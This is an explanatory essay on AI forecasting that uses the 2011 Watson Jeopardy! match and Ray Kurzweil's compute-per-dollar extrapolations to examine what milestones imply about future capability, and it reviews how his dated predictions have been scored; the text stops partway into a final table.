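# Technology trend-spotting and AI milestones as guides to future AI capability

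## Trend-spotting, milestones and the 2011 dispute over Watson

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often start with trend-spotting, which means taking a machine's recent achievement, such as beating a champion or passing an exam, as a sign of where the technology is heading. It differs from trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it, although the same person may do both. A well-documented case dates from February 2011, when IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two human champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. That same month, Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel, who both write about the future of AI, published quite different accounts of what the win meant.

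### The match

In *Jeopardy!* three contestants face a board of 30 clues in six categories. The host reads a clue, and the first contestant to press a buzzer answers. A right answer wins the clue's value and a wrong one loses it, so contestants have to judge how sure they are before they press. On a few hidden "Daily Double" clues, and on the "Final Jeopardy" clue that ends each game, they bet money they have already won.

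In *Building Watson* (2010), the IBM team's technical overview, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues analyzed nearly 2,000 past *Jeopardy!* games to see how winners perform. Winners typically got to answer 40 to 50 percent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 percent of those. Watson's two opponents were the strongest players the show had produced. Ken Jennings won 74 games in a row in 2004, answering 62 percent of the clues and getting 92 percent of those right. Brad Rutter had won more than $3 million, according to Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History. Rutter had also beaten Jennings in a 2005 tournament, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *IBM's Watson on 'Jeopardy'* (2011).

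IBM hosted the recording on January 14, 2011, at its research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, before an audience of company executives and clients. The broadcast ran over three evenings, February 14 to 16, and covered two complete games whose totals counted together. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, the *New York Times* report of the last evening, gave these running totals:

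| | After the first evening | After the second evening | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $5,000 | $35,734 | $77,147 |
| Ken Jennings | $2,000 | $4,800 | $24,000 |
| Brad Rutter | $5,000 | $10,400 | $21,600 |

Watson's win was less secure than the final margin makes it look. Late in the second game, Jennings needed the last Daily Double to have any hope of catching up. He wrote in Slate that he had narrowed its location to two clues and chose the $1,200 one. Watson then chose the $1,600 one and found the Daily Double. IBM's researchers acknowledged that if Jennings had found it and won his bet, the match might have come down to Final Jeopardy.

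Buzzer speed also mattered. A light tells contestants when they may press, and anyone who presses early loses about a quarter of a second. Good human players anticipate the light. Watson waited for it, but when confident it could press in as little as 10 milliseconds, and in one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. In a blog post the day after the last episode, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) suggested that the players should simply have taken turns. He thought Watson would still have done amazingly well, but that the contest would have been much closer.

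Watson also made one famous mistake. In the category "U.S. Cities", a clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago. It had very low confidence in this answer and lost only the $947 it had bet.

### Two readings of the result

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist known for arguing that information technologies improve exponentially, called Watson a "stunning example" of computers entering human language. In *When computers beat humans on Jeopardy!*, published on February 17, 2011, he argued that the game involves puns, metaphor, irony and humor, and that Watson's win made it harder to claim that some human tasks will always be beyond computers. He set the win beside other developments, including Google's driverless cars, which by his figure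 had covered 140,000 miles in California. He expected language processing like Watson's to appear in search engines over the next five years, and he thought it "only a matter of time" before computers passed the Turing test, in which a program tries to convince human judges that it is a person. The article is a fairly pure example of trend-spotting because it treats Watson as one of several signs of the same trend.

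Goertzel is an AI researcher whose own work aims at machines with general intelligence. He did not dispute Kurzweil's ability to see where technology is going, and called him "a master technology trendspotter". His disagreement was about the technology inside Watson. He argued that its techniques were not new and represented little direct progress toward AI's main goals. He thought Watson's win showed that engineers had refined a known technique until it worked very well within set limits.

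Neither Kurzweil nor Goertzel doubted that Watson could play the game. Kurzweil's claim was about the range of things computers can do and how that range grows, while Goertzel's was about how far researchers had come in understanding intelligence. The two claims are largely compatible. The disagreement matters when someone uses the match to predict what comes next, because a growing range of abilities suggests that more will follow soon, while a well-polished old technique may be close to its limit.

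### Demonstrations and milestones

A demonstration shows publicly that a system can do a stated task under stated conditions, which are easy to forget once the result makes headlines. For Watson's match, IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, as well as categories that the host has to explain aloud. Watson received each clue as electronic text. It had no internet connection and worked from material its builders had stored in it. It could not hear the other players, and at one point it repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given.

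How much this matters is debatable. One of Aaronson's readers argued that the match had followed the show's rules exactly and had made nothing easier or harder for the machine. Aaronson replied that feeding Watson the text was already an accommodation, though a reasonable one, and that giving the humans a realistic chance on the buzzer would have been another.

A milestone is a demonstration that people widely treat as marking a stage in AI's progress, so it depends partly on its audience. Before its two televised games, Watson had played dozens of practice games at IBM against former contestants, including 55 against players good enough to have reached the show's annual Tournament of Champions. Hardly anyone outside the company treated the practice games as a turning point, though they were a much larger sample of Watson's play. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that IBM wanted a challenge to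 rival the scientific and popular interest of Deep Blue, its chess computer, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A trend-spotter who picks Watson as a sign of AI's progress is therefore relying on a challenge that IBM chose years earlier, partly because people would notice it.

### Special-purpose systems, general-purpose models and general ability

A special-purpose system is one that engineers build and tune for a single task. Deep Blue is a clear example. Watson is harder to classify because *Jeopardy!* covers nearly every subject. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the IBM team counted 2,500 different words for the type of answer required, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so a hand-built list of answer types would have been of limited use. The team said it wanted to create general-purpose, reusable language technology and test it on the quiz. Aaronson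 found great skepticism about this among people he talked to around MIT, who suspected that Watson was a highly optimized *Jeopardy!* machine that might someday find another use.

The version of Watson that played in 2011 fits the definition, whatever the technology could later become. Although the clues covered many subjects, its task was narrow. It had to take a short written clue, return a short factual answer, and decide whether to risk money on it. It also had betting strategies specific to the game.

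A general-purpose model, by contrast, can attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose AI" in much this sense, for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are examples. A user can ask GPT-5 to draft a letter by typing a request, whereas getting the 2011 Watson to do so would have taken a team of engineers.

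General ability is the capacity to handle new and varied tasks, including ones the builders did not prepare for. This is a stronger notion than being able to attempt many tasks, since a model can do some of them badly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which means both breadth and depth. It describes current systems as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

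*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, such as attention and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and control it). Watson perhaps had a little metacognition, since it estimated how likely its answer was to be right and stayed silent when the estimate was low. The framework is designed to measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. Watson's restriction to quiz clues would therefore count against it, but the age of its techniques, which bothered Goertzel, would not.

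### Four inferences from one event

People who hear of a milestone tend to draw some mix of four conclusions: the technique works, the system is generally capable, useful products will follow soon, and progress is faster than expected. Each conclusion needs its own evidence because they concern different things, although people can easily confuse them right after a win.

The televised games are surprisingly weak evidence even for the modest claim that Watson's technique works. The team's tests on many clues support that claim much better than the $77,147 Watson won. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues warned that a small number of games gives no statistically meaningful measure of how well a system answers questions, because bets and lucky clues affect the winnings so much. They preferred to measure, over many clues, the share the system chooses to answer and the share of those it gets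 right. For these tests, the team drew questions at random from past games. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, explained that this kept them from unconsciously picking questions they thought Watson could handle.

Showing that Watson had general ability would require results from other kinds of task, not just more quiz clues. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any set of observations fits several rival generalizations, which agree on everything seen so far but differ on the next case. Watson's correct answers fit both "understands questions in English" and "finds the short phrase that goes with a *Jeopardy!* clue". Only a task on which the two descriptions predict different results can distinguish them. Results within the quiz hinted at this difference. An IBM scientist sorted the test questions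 by date and found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show had made its clues quirkier and more entertaining.

IBM encouraged people to expect products based on Watson. Its executives spoke of a physician's assistant with voice recognition in as little as 18 months, and of a version for shoppers. Such a forecast needs evidence from real users doing real work, including how often the product fails and whether anyone catches the failures. How a product is built, or how its predecessor performed in public, is a poor substitute. Reynolds describes a more recent case in which sellers of AI tools for legal research advertised them as free of invented answers because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation found invented answers on more than 17 percent of queries.

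Claiming that progress is faster than expected requires an earlier expectation to compare it with, preferably a written one. Whether Watson came sooner than expected depends on whose expectations are used. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, told Markoff that nobody would have thought it possible 20 years earlier. Most people inside IBM had doubted it could be done at all. But Ferrucci's group, which knew the problem best, estimated three to five years in a feasibility study it finished at the end of 2006, and the match took place within that range, a little over four years later.

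Aaronson said Watson had made him less pessimistic about human-like AI. He cut his estimate of the time until the singularity, when machine intelligence would far exceed ours, from about 5,000 years to about 4,000, though he said he had made up both numbers. He also argued that if nobody could have built Watson ten years earlier, that would favor the view that AI had lacked computing power and memory rather than an insight into how the brain is organized. One reader noted that Watson's hardware could reportedly run 80 trillion operations a second, compared with 4.9 trillion for the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2000. Another doubted that Watson needed all that power and gave more of the credit to Wikipedia.

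Separate evidence for each inference may still fail to add up to a chain. Reynolds writes the point as a formula:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two steps of an argument, Warr means that the evidence for a step is good enough for its intended use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the argument that takes $C_1$ and then $C_2$. Good evidence for both steps does not guarantee good evidence for the whole, because $C_1$ may end with something different from what $C_2$ starts with. A shared name, such as Watson, can hide the difference. In 2013 Ferrucci described the medical system his team was then building as a machine dedicated to diagnosis and treatment that would question its users and show them its evidence, which the quiz-playing system never did. Even a successful trial of the medical system would not have shown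 that the quiz win had been a reason to expect that success.

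## How Kurzweil turns a current development into a forecast

Many of Kurzweil's dated forecasts come from a calculation he had used for decades before the Watson match, although his article on Watson reads like a reaction to the news. The calculation grew out of his work as an inventor. In *The Singularity*, a talk on the website Edge, Kurzweil explained that most inventors fail because the market is not ready, even when the invention works. An invention takes years to finish, so he wanted to know what the world would look like by then, and he began building mathematical models of how computers and other technologies improve.

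### From a curve to a date

Kurzweil starts with a quantity that has a long record, usually the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. He plots it on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The chart in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, runs from 1939 to 2023 and uses the best value for money that any machine had achieved. In a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he gave the first value as 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and the latest as 135 billion. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase. The two figures give an increase of about 19 quadrillionfold, but the error amounts to only two doublings, against a total of 54.

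Next he estimates how many calculations per second a task needs, and reads off the year in which the line gets there. As a formula:

$$t^{*} = t_0 + T \log_2\!\left(\frac{R}{B\,p_0}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys in the starting year $t_0$, $B$ is the budget in dollars, $R$ is the number of calculations per second the task requires, $T$ is the doubling time in years, and $t^{*}$ is the forecast date. If a task requires eight times as much computing as the budget buys today, the amount a dollar buys must double three times. That takes four years at the doubling time of sixteen months that Kurzweil gives in the 2024 book.

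Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of $R$, errors in $R$ move it relatively little. If the true requirement is ten times the estimate, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, a little over four years. Errors in $T$ are worse because they scale the whole wait. Someone who assumes a doubling every year when it really takes sixteen months will predict that an event 20 years away is 15 years away.

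In the last, looser step, Kurzweil treats a machine's impressive achievement as confirmation that progress is on schedule. He writes in the 2024 book that he had expected AI to need "a great variety of intellectual achievements" by 2020 for a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. He then lists *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go among the challenges AI has mastered. He brings in these developments after he has already read the date off the chart.

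Kurzweil expects the trend to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he described technology as an evolutionary process in which each new capability is used to develop the next, so each stage goes faster than the one before. Under the full version of the law, information technologies improve exponentially, and the rate of improvement itself rises. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his best-known statement of the law, from 2001, in which he predicted that the 21st century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

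Kurzweil has changed how he describes the evidence for a rising rate. Speaking at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said he had expected a straight line on his exponential graph but found one that curved upward. He said computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. In the 2024 interview he called the graph "an absolutely straight line" and found its straightness remarkable. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time. His recent doubling time of sixteen months is also longer than the one year he gave in 2000. These recent figures therefore support exponential growth but not a rate that keeps rising.

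### A chess champion by 1998

Chess is the best case for the method. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the 1980s and published in 1990, Kurzweil asked how many moves ahead a program would have to look to play like the world champion, whose rating he put at just under 2800 (chess ratings are based on results, and stronger players have higher ones). He then used the rate at which special-purpose chess computers were getting faster to predict that a program would reach that level in 1998. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and at the symposium Kurzweil called his forecast "overly conservative by one year".

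In his magazine column *A Formula for Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) explained why faster computers play better chess. The program he described follows one rule, which is to choose its best move on the assumption that its opponent will do the same. It lists every legal move, then every reply, then every reply to that. Following each line to the end of the game would give perfect play, but he calculated that the first move alone would take about 40 billion years. A practical program therefore stops after a certain number of moves and judges the position by something simple, such as the value of the pieces left on the board.

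Looking ahead one more move or countermove multiplies the work by about eight, which is three doublings. With computing power doubling every year, a program can look one move further ahead about every three years, so its skill grows slowly and steadily while the hardware improves exponentially.

When a rating rises this steadily, dividing the remaining gap by the yearly gain gives a forecast. In his 1992 column, Kurzweil put the best chess computers at about 2600, gaining 45 points a year, and the human champion at 2800. He concluded that computers would overtake all human players within a few years. Dividing the 200-point gap by 45 gives 4.4 years, or early 1997 counting from September 1992. Deep Blue beat the champion in May 1997.

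The longer record fits too. In *ROBOT* (1998), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec charted the rise of chess machines from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of 46 points a year. The number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold over the same period, or about 23 doublings, so each doubling came with roughly 80 points. Computing doesn't account for all of this gain, since Moravec also lists a handful of good ideas, stores of known openings and endings, and better ways to score a position. After the Deep Blue match, *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and compared them with extrapolations of the same two kinds, one from positions examined per second and one from rating points gained per year.

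Few other tasks are as convenient to forecast as chess, which had a numerical scale covering both people and machines, a nearly fixed target, and a known kind of program that kept improving with faster hardware. Kurzweil recognized the limits of this approach in 1992. He classed Go as a problem that looking ahead could not solve alone, because a meaningful sequence of moves is too long, and he suggested that neural networks, which learn from examples, might supply the missing judgment. His guess about the technique was good, but without a working program to measure, he had no figure for $R$ and gave no date.

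### Watson on a single server

In his February 2011 article, Kurzweil applied similar arithmetic to Watson, which ran on 90 servers. The number of doublings needed for one server to do the work of 90 is

$$\log_2 90 \approx 6.5$$

Kurzweil's forecast that a single machine could do Watson's computing in "about seven years", or around 2018, is based on a doubling every year. If each doubling took sixteen months, the wait would be closer to nine years.

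Kurzweil's later figures allow a rough check of this forecast. At the 135 billion calculations per second per dollar that he gave in 2024, Watson's reported 80 trillion operations a second would cost about $600. Going back from 2023 to 2018 at one doubling every sixteen months raises the price to about $8,000, a reasonable price for a server, so the forecast seems to have been about right. The comparison favors him, because his chart uses the best value on the market and Watson's operations may have been more demanding than those the chart counts.

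This forecast concerns only the cost of running a program that already exists. The extra doublings would have let IBM play the same quiz at the same standard for much less money, which matters to anyone who wants to sell the technology. But fitting Watson on one server instead of a roomful would not make it any better at conversation.

For the chess forecast, Kurzweil had to take the harder step of estimating in advance how much computing a new level of skill would require, and Deep Blue could have shown that he was wrong. He made no comparable forecast for *Jeopardy!* in the 2011 article. Watson's win showed that 90 servers were enough for this particular program, but it did not test an earlier estimate of the computing the game needed.

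### Human-level AI in 2029

For human-level AI, Kurzweil bases the required level on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he put it at $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he used $10^{16}$ as enough to reproduce what the brain does, and $10^{19}$ for a simulation that copied the finer behavior of every neuron. In the 2024 interview he said he had "figured we needed about a trillion".

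Moravec reached a figure in between by a different method. In the essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he started with robot vision programs, which use about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina, and got $10^{14}$ instructions per second. He thought chess supported this method, since Deep Blue's special chips did the work of an ordinary computer about one-thirtieth as powerful as his estimate for the brain.

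The table shows how far each estimate would move the date from the one implied by an estimate of a trillion, if the budget stays the same and computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months.

| Estimate | Calculations per second | Extra doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2024 | $10^{12}$ | 0 | none |
| Moravec | $10^{14}$ | 6.6 | 9 years |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $10^{16}$ | 13.3 | 18 years |
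| Kurzweil, 1999 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 14.3 | 19 years |

Kurzweil's figures from 1999 and 2024 differ by a factor of 20,000. Taking the logarithm shrinks that difference, but it is still about 14 doublings, or 14 years at the yearly doubling he assumed in 2000.

More charitably, Kurzweil may have meant a trillion calculations per second *for each dollar*, since the chart he was discussing in 2024 measures computing per dollar. A $20,000 machine would then match his 1999 estimate of the brain exactly. On this reading his estimate has not changed, but the forecast depends heavily on how much someone is willing to spend, and he named no budget in the interview.

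Even with the same trend line and the same estimate of the brain's computing capacity, the forecast date depends heavily on the budget. In 2023, a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second, so about $150,000 was already enough to match the 1999 estimate. A $1,000 computer would need seven more doublings to match it, which puts the date around 2033. For an AI company $150,000 is trivial, but Kurzweil usually used $1,000 as the yardstick in his earlier work.

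By that measure, hardware has fallen behind his schedule. According to a timetable of his forecasts in the German magazine Computerwoche, $1,000 would buy $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2020. His figure from 2024 implies about $1.35 \times 10^{14}$, which is between 1 and 2 percent of the forecast, depending on the inflation adjustment.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 has nevertheless not changed since 1999. One reason is that he never based it on hardware alone. The Computerwoche timetable leaves about a decade between a $1,000 machine with $10^{16}$ calculations per second and AI that matches human intelligence "in range and subtlety". The chart doesn't show how long that gap should be, so Kurzweil had to judge it himself. He may well be right about 2029. But if both the required level and the pace of hardware can change this much without moving the date, the formula seems to contribute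 less to it than he suggested in the interview, where he said he used the chart for most of his predictions.

### Would the curve have happened anyway?

A trend without an agreed explanation is hard to test. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed a "counterfactual resiliency check", which involves imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the trend would still have appeared. If a small, plausible change would have broken the trend, then either the trend depends on luck or the usual account of history is wrong.

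Kurzweil's law does badly on the check when he applies it to the whole of evolution and technology. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have caused European nations to collapse before the Renaissance. Anyone who thinks a law fixed the timing of evolution and technology has to reject much of accepted biology and history. Armstrong and colleagues searched for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who endorsed the law and found none. They concluded that it was "almost certainly in error" and worked best as a literary device.

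The law does much better as a description of modern computing. It is hard to imagine a plausible history in which technological civilization continued for the past fifty years but computing did not improve exponentially. The trend has also survived changes in the underlying technology, so removing any one invention would probably not have stopped it. The check did reveal one possible hidden assumption, that the trend needs a free market.

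This is decent support for one part of the method, because it gives some reason to think that the growth in computing was not a fluke. A robust trend can still slow down when it reaches a physical or economic limit, though. The finding also has no bearing on $R$, since the history of chips could have gone the same way whether thinking takes $10^{12}$ or $10^{19}$ calculations per second. Armstrong and colleagues also had volunteers assess Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, and the volunteers rated them true or weakly true in 42 percent of assessments. Armstrong and colleagues advised paying more attention to his model than to his personal judgment, partly because he rated his own record far more highly than the volunteers did.

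The engineer Dan Luu objects to how Kurzweil draws the curve. According to Luu, Kurzweil based his claim that computing was speeding up on a plot of several points from the age of silicon chips and one much older point, from before silicon, when the technology was improving at a different pace. The old point pulled the left side of the fitted curve down, which made the right side bend upward. Kurzweil then treated the bend as exponential growth in the growth rate.

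Luu adds that chip engineers at the time had a simpler explanation. The industry published a roadmap for how fast transistors should shrink, and companies raced to beat it, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential. Engineers expected that to end, and they expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the same gains in speed. Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve, so none of this affected his forecast.

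The later data mostly support Luu on the acceleration, as Kurzweil's own straight line shows, but they favor Kurzweil more on exponential growth. Luu writes that people who knew the field thought even ordinary exponential growth in computer performance would be lucky. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing by the time of the 2024 book as in 2005, or one doubling roughly every sixteen months.

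Whether the rate rises matters most for distant dates. Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached that date. In his 2005 book he expected $1,000 to buy about $10^{17}$ calculations per second in the early 2030s and $10^{26}$ by the mid-2040s. That billionfold increase requires 30 doublings in perhaps 13 years, or one about every five months. If each doubling took sixteen months, all 30 would take 40 years, and $1,000 would not buy that much computing until the 2070s. Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that he still expected the singularity in 2045, although he described it there as people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud.

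Kurzweil's choice of quantity can also go wrong. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, published on LessWrong, calls his many charts a useful lesson in exponential growth but suggests that he picked the technologies that fit. Luu's example is life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining "almost a half a year every year" and would gain more than a year per year within a decade. According to Luu, the real figures were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and growth was roughly linear, so there was no exponential curve to extend. In 2024 Kurzweil put the gain at about four months a year and expected it to reach a full year between 2029 and 2035, about two decades later than he had first forecast.

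### Software and the brain

In October 2011, eight months after Watson's win, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the 2045 date in *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

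They argued that brain science advances irregularly, with occasional big discoveries, and shows no sign of exponential growth. It also faces what they called a complexity brake, meaning that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Copying a brain does not avoid this problem, because even an excellent scan must be combined with knowledge of how the parts behave. They thought AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch, was far from its goal and subject to the same brake.

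AI Impacts notes that the weak point in Allen and Greaves's argument is its lack of measurements. Slow, uneven progress can still reach a goal by a given date, so the argument needs estimates of how far there is to go and how fast researchers are moving. Kurzweil did give numbers, although they were for hardware.

Kurzweil's rebuttal appeared the same month. The blog post *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reproduces its opening, where he complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. Allen had cited only the 2001 essay, and Kurzweil said he wrote the book specifically to answer critics who thought that software was "stuck in the mud" or the brain too complicated. The writer Lincoln Cannon replied more directly in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. But Allen's point about scans still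 applies, because someone building the simulation has to know what each part does.

Kurzweil gives a stronger answer in his 2024 book, with the benefit of hindsight. Engineers train a neural network by feeding it examples and adjusting the strength of its connections until it gives good answers, rather than by writing out the rules for a task. Kurzweil recalls a 1964 visit to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who showed him a one-layer network that recognized printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would fix this but had not tried it. For decades, networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than was practical. By Kurzweil's figures, computing per dollar grew by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016, and neural networks took off in the mid-2010s.

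The general-purpose models that followed are evidence against Allen and Greaves's argument about the brain. Engineers built GPT-4 and its successors without scanning a brain or having a detailed theory of how it works, so the complexity brake on neuroscience did not stop them. They built from scratch, an approach Allen and Greaves had considered unpromising, and the same general method kept improving as companies gave it more computing power. But progress did not follow Kurzweil's route in detail either. In Computerwoche, he forecast that computers would simulate the entire human brain by 2025, and general-purpose models did not depend on such a simulation.

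Allen and Greaves were right that hardware is not enough. Kurzweil himself credits "algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data" for the recent breakthroughs. In the formula, software matters through $R$, because the computing a task needs depends on the program that performs it. If nobody knows how to write a suitable program, $R$ is a guess based on the brain. Once a program exists, people can make it more efficient. If better software halves the requirement every $S$ years while hardware doubles every $T$ years, the wait becomes

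$$t^{*} - t_0 = \frac{\log_2\!\left(R_0 / (B\,p_0)\right)}{1/T + 1/S}$$

where $R_0$ is the requirement at the start. Suppose software halves the requirement every two years and hardware doubles every sixteen months. A wait of 20 years from hardware alone then shrinks to 12. So software can bring the date forward as well as hold it back, which is a possibility that Allen and Greaves largely dismissed. The formula still cannot predict when someone will find the first program that works at all, and that was the more serious part of their objection.

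### Forecasting from the news

John Naisbitt, who wrote the 1982 bestseller *Megatrends*, spotted trends without any of these tools. His staff measured how much space local newspapers gave each subject. Because space for news is limited, one subject gains it only when another loses it, and the researchers took these shifts as a sign of what people were coming to care about. This method can detect changes in politics or family life that nobody has charted. However, it measures attention, which may rise because a technology works or because it makes a good story, and it has no equivalent of $R$ for turning a trend into a date. Luu found Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, though their general picture was probably better than those of most futurists in Luu's sample.

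Kurzweil's use of current developments is closer to Naisbitt's than his charts suggest. In the June 2024 interview, he kept his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and said it would probably come sooner. Besides his chart, he cited AI's progress over the previous two years, Moderna's use of AI to find its COVID vaccine in two days, and AlphaFold 2, an AI system that had predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins after people had worked out about 170,000. Though these are notable achievements, Kurzweil had not estimated beforehand how much computing any of them would need, so his chart would not have had to change if AlphaFold 2 had arrived five years later. For chess, he had committed himself to a required level of computing and a year, and a win by Kasparov in 1998 would have counted against him.

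## How accurate the trend-spotters have been

Kurzweil also made dated predictions about subjects other than chess. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for other people to check, and several have. Kurzweil has put his own success rate as high as 94 percent, while Luu puts it at 7 percent.

### The scores

Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 twice in 2010. In January the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of them looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. The science journalist John Rennie recounts the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. In *How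 My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he called 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, tried a quick check of his own in *Kurzweil's predictions*, a post on the website LessWrong. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009 and picked ten at random. He judged five of them at least weakly true, four at least weakly false, and one too mixed to call. Since ten is a small sample, he also worked out which success rates would fit it. Suppose that every success rate $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and that the mixed prediction is as likely to be true as false. After the ten verdicts, the probability of each rate is proportional to

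$$(1-p)^5 p^5 + (1-p)^4 p^6 = p^5 (1-p)^4$$

This distribution has a mean of about 54 percent and leaves less than a 1 percent chance that the true rate is as high as the 86 percent Kurzweil claimed in October. When Armstrong changed his two most doubtful verdicts to favor Kurzweil, that chance rose to only about 6 percent. The calculation accounts for chance in which ten predictions were selected, but it assumes Armstrong's verdicts are correct. One reader who scored the same ten predictions found only one or two right.

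Armstrong therefore recruited the volunteers whose verdicts the 2014 paper used. According to the methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in a separate random order. Nine people made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, working through the volunteering site Youtopia, could choose which statements to judge. The first group judged statements true or weakly true in 42 percent of its assessments and false or weakly false in 46 percent. For the Youtopia group, the figures were 30 and 57 percent, according to the results post for *Assessing Kurzweil*.

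In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* describes this larger study, in which 34 people made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. They rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide on the rest.

| Scorer | Predicted for | Items scored | At least weakly true | At least weakly false |
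|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong | 2009 | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

Luu's 7 percent and Kurzweil's 86 percent, which people often compare, come from different lists of predictions. Kurzweil scored one book's predictions for 2009. Luu used a Wikipedia list because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86 percent. That list ran from a voice-activated typewriter, due in 1985, to the predictions for 2019. Luu found 4 of 59 gradable predictions correct, or 7 of 62 on a more generous count, and thought the correct ones were mostly boring, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse.

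Luu also objects that Armstrong's published percentages for the 2019 grades count votes rather than predictions. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 predictions rounded to "true", which would make the success rate 3 percent. But only 32, or 30 percent, rounded to "false", although 52 percent of the votes were for false. An average moves toward the middle when judges disagree, so it makes both extremes rarer. Neither method is a good way to measure how many predictions came true, but the votes at least show how divided the judges were.

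Luu also objects that volunteers could skip statements, which matters more for 2009 than for 2019. The 2019 volunteers supplied 86 percent of all possible ratings, so the gaps can't have changed the result much. For 2009, volunteers supplied only 34 percent, and one of them, Olivia Schaefer, contributed almost a third of those ratings. To check whether this had distorted the result, Armstrong averaged across the nine volunteers instead of across all their votes, and found very little difference.

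### One prediction, several verdicts

Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 was that "cables are disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-distance wireless. Whether this counts as correct depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
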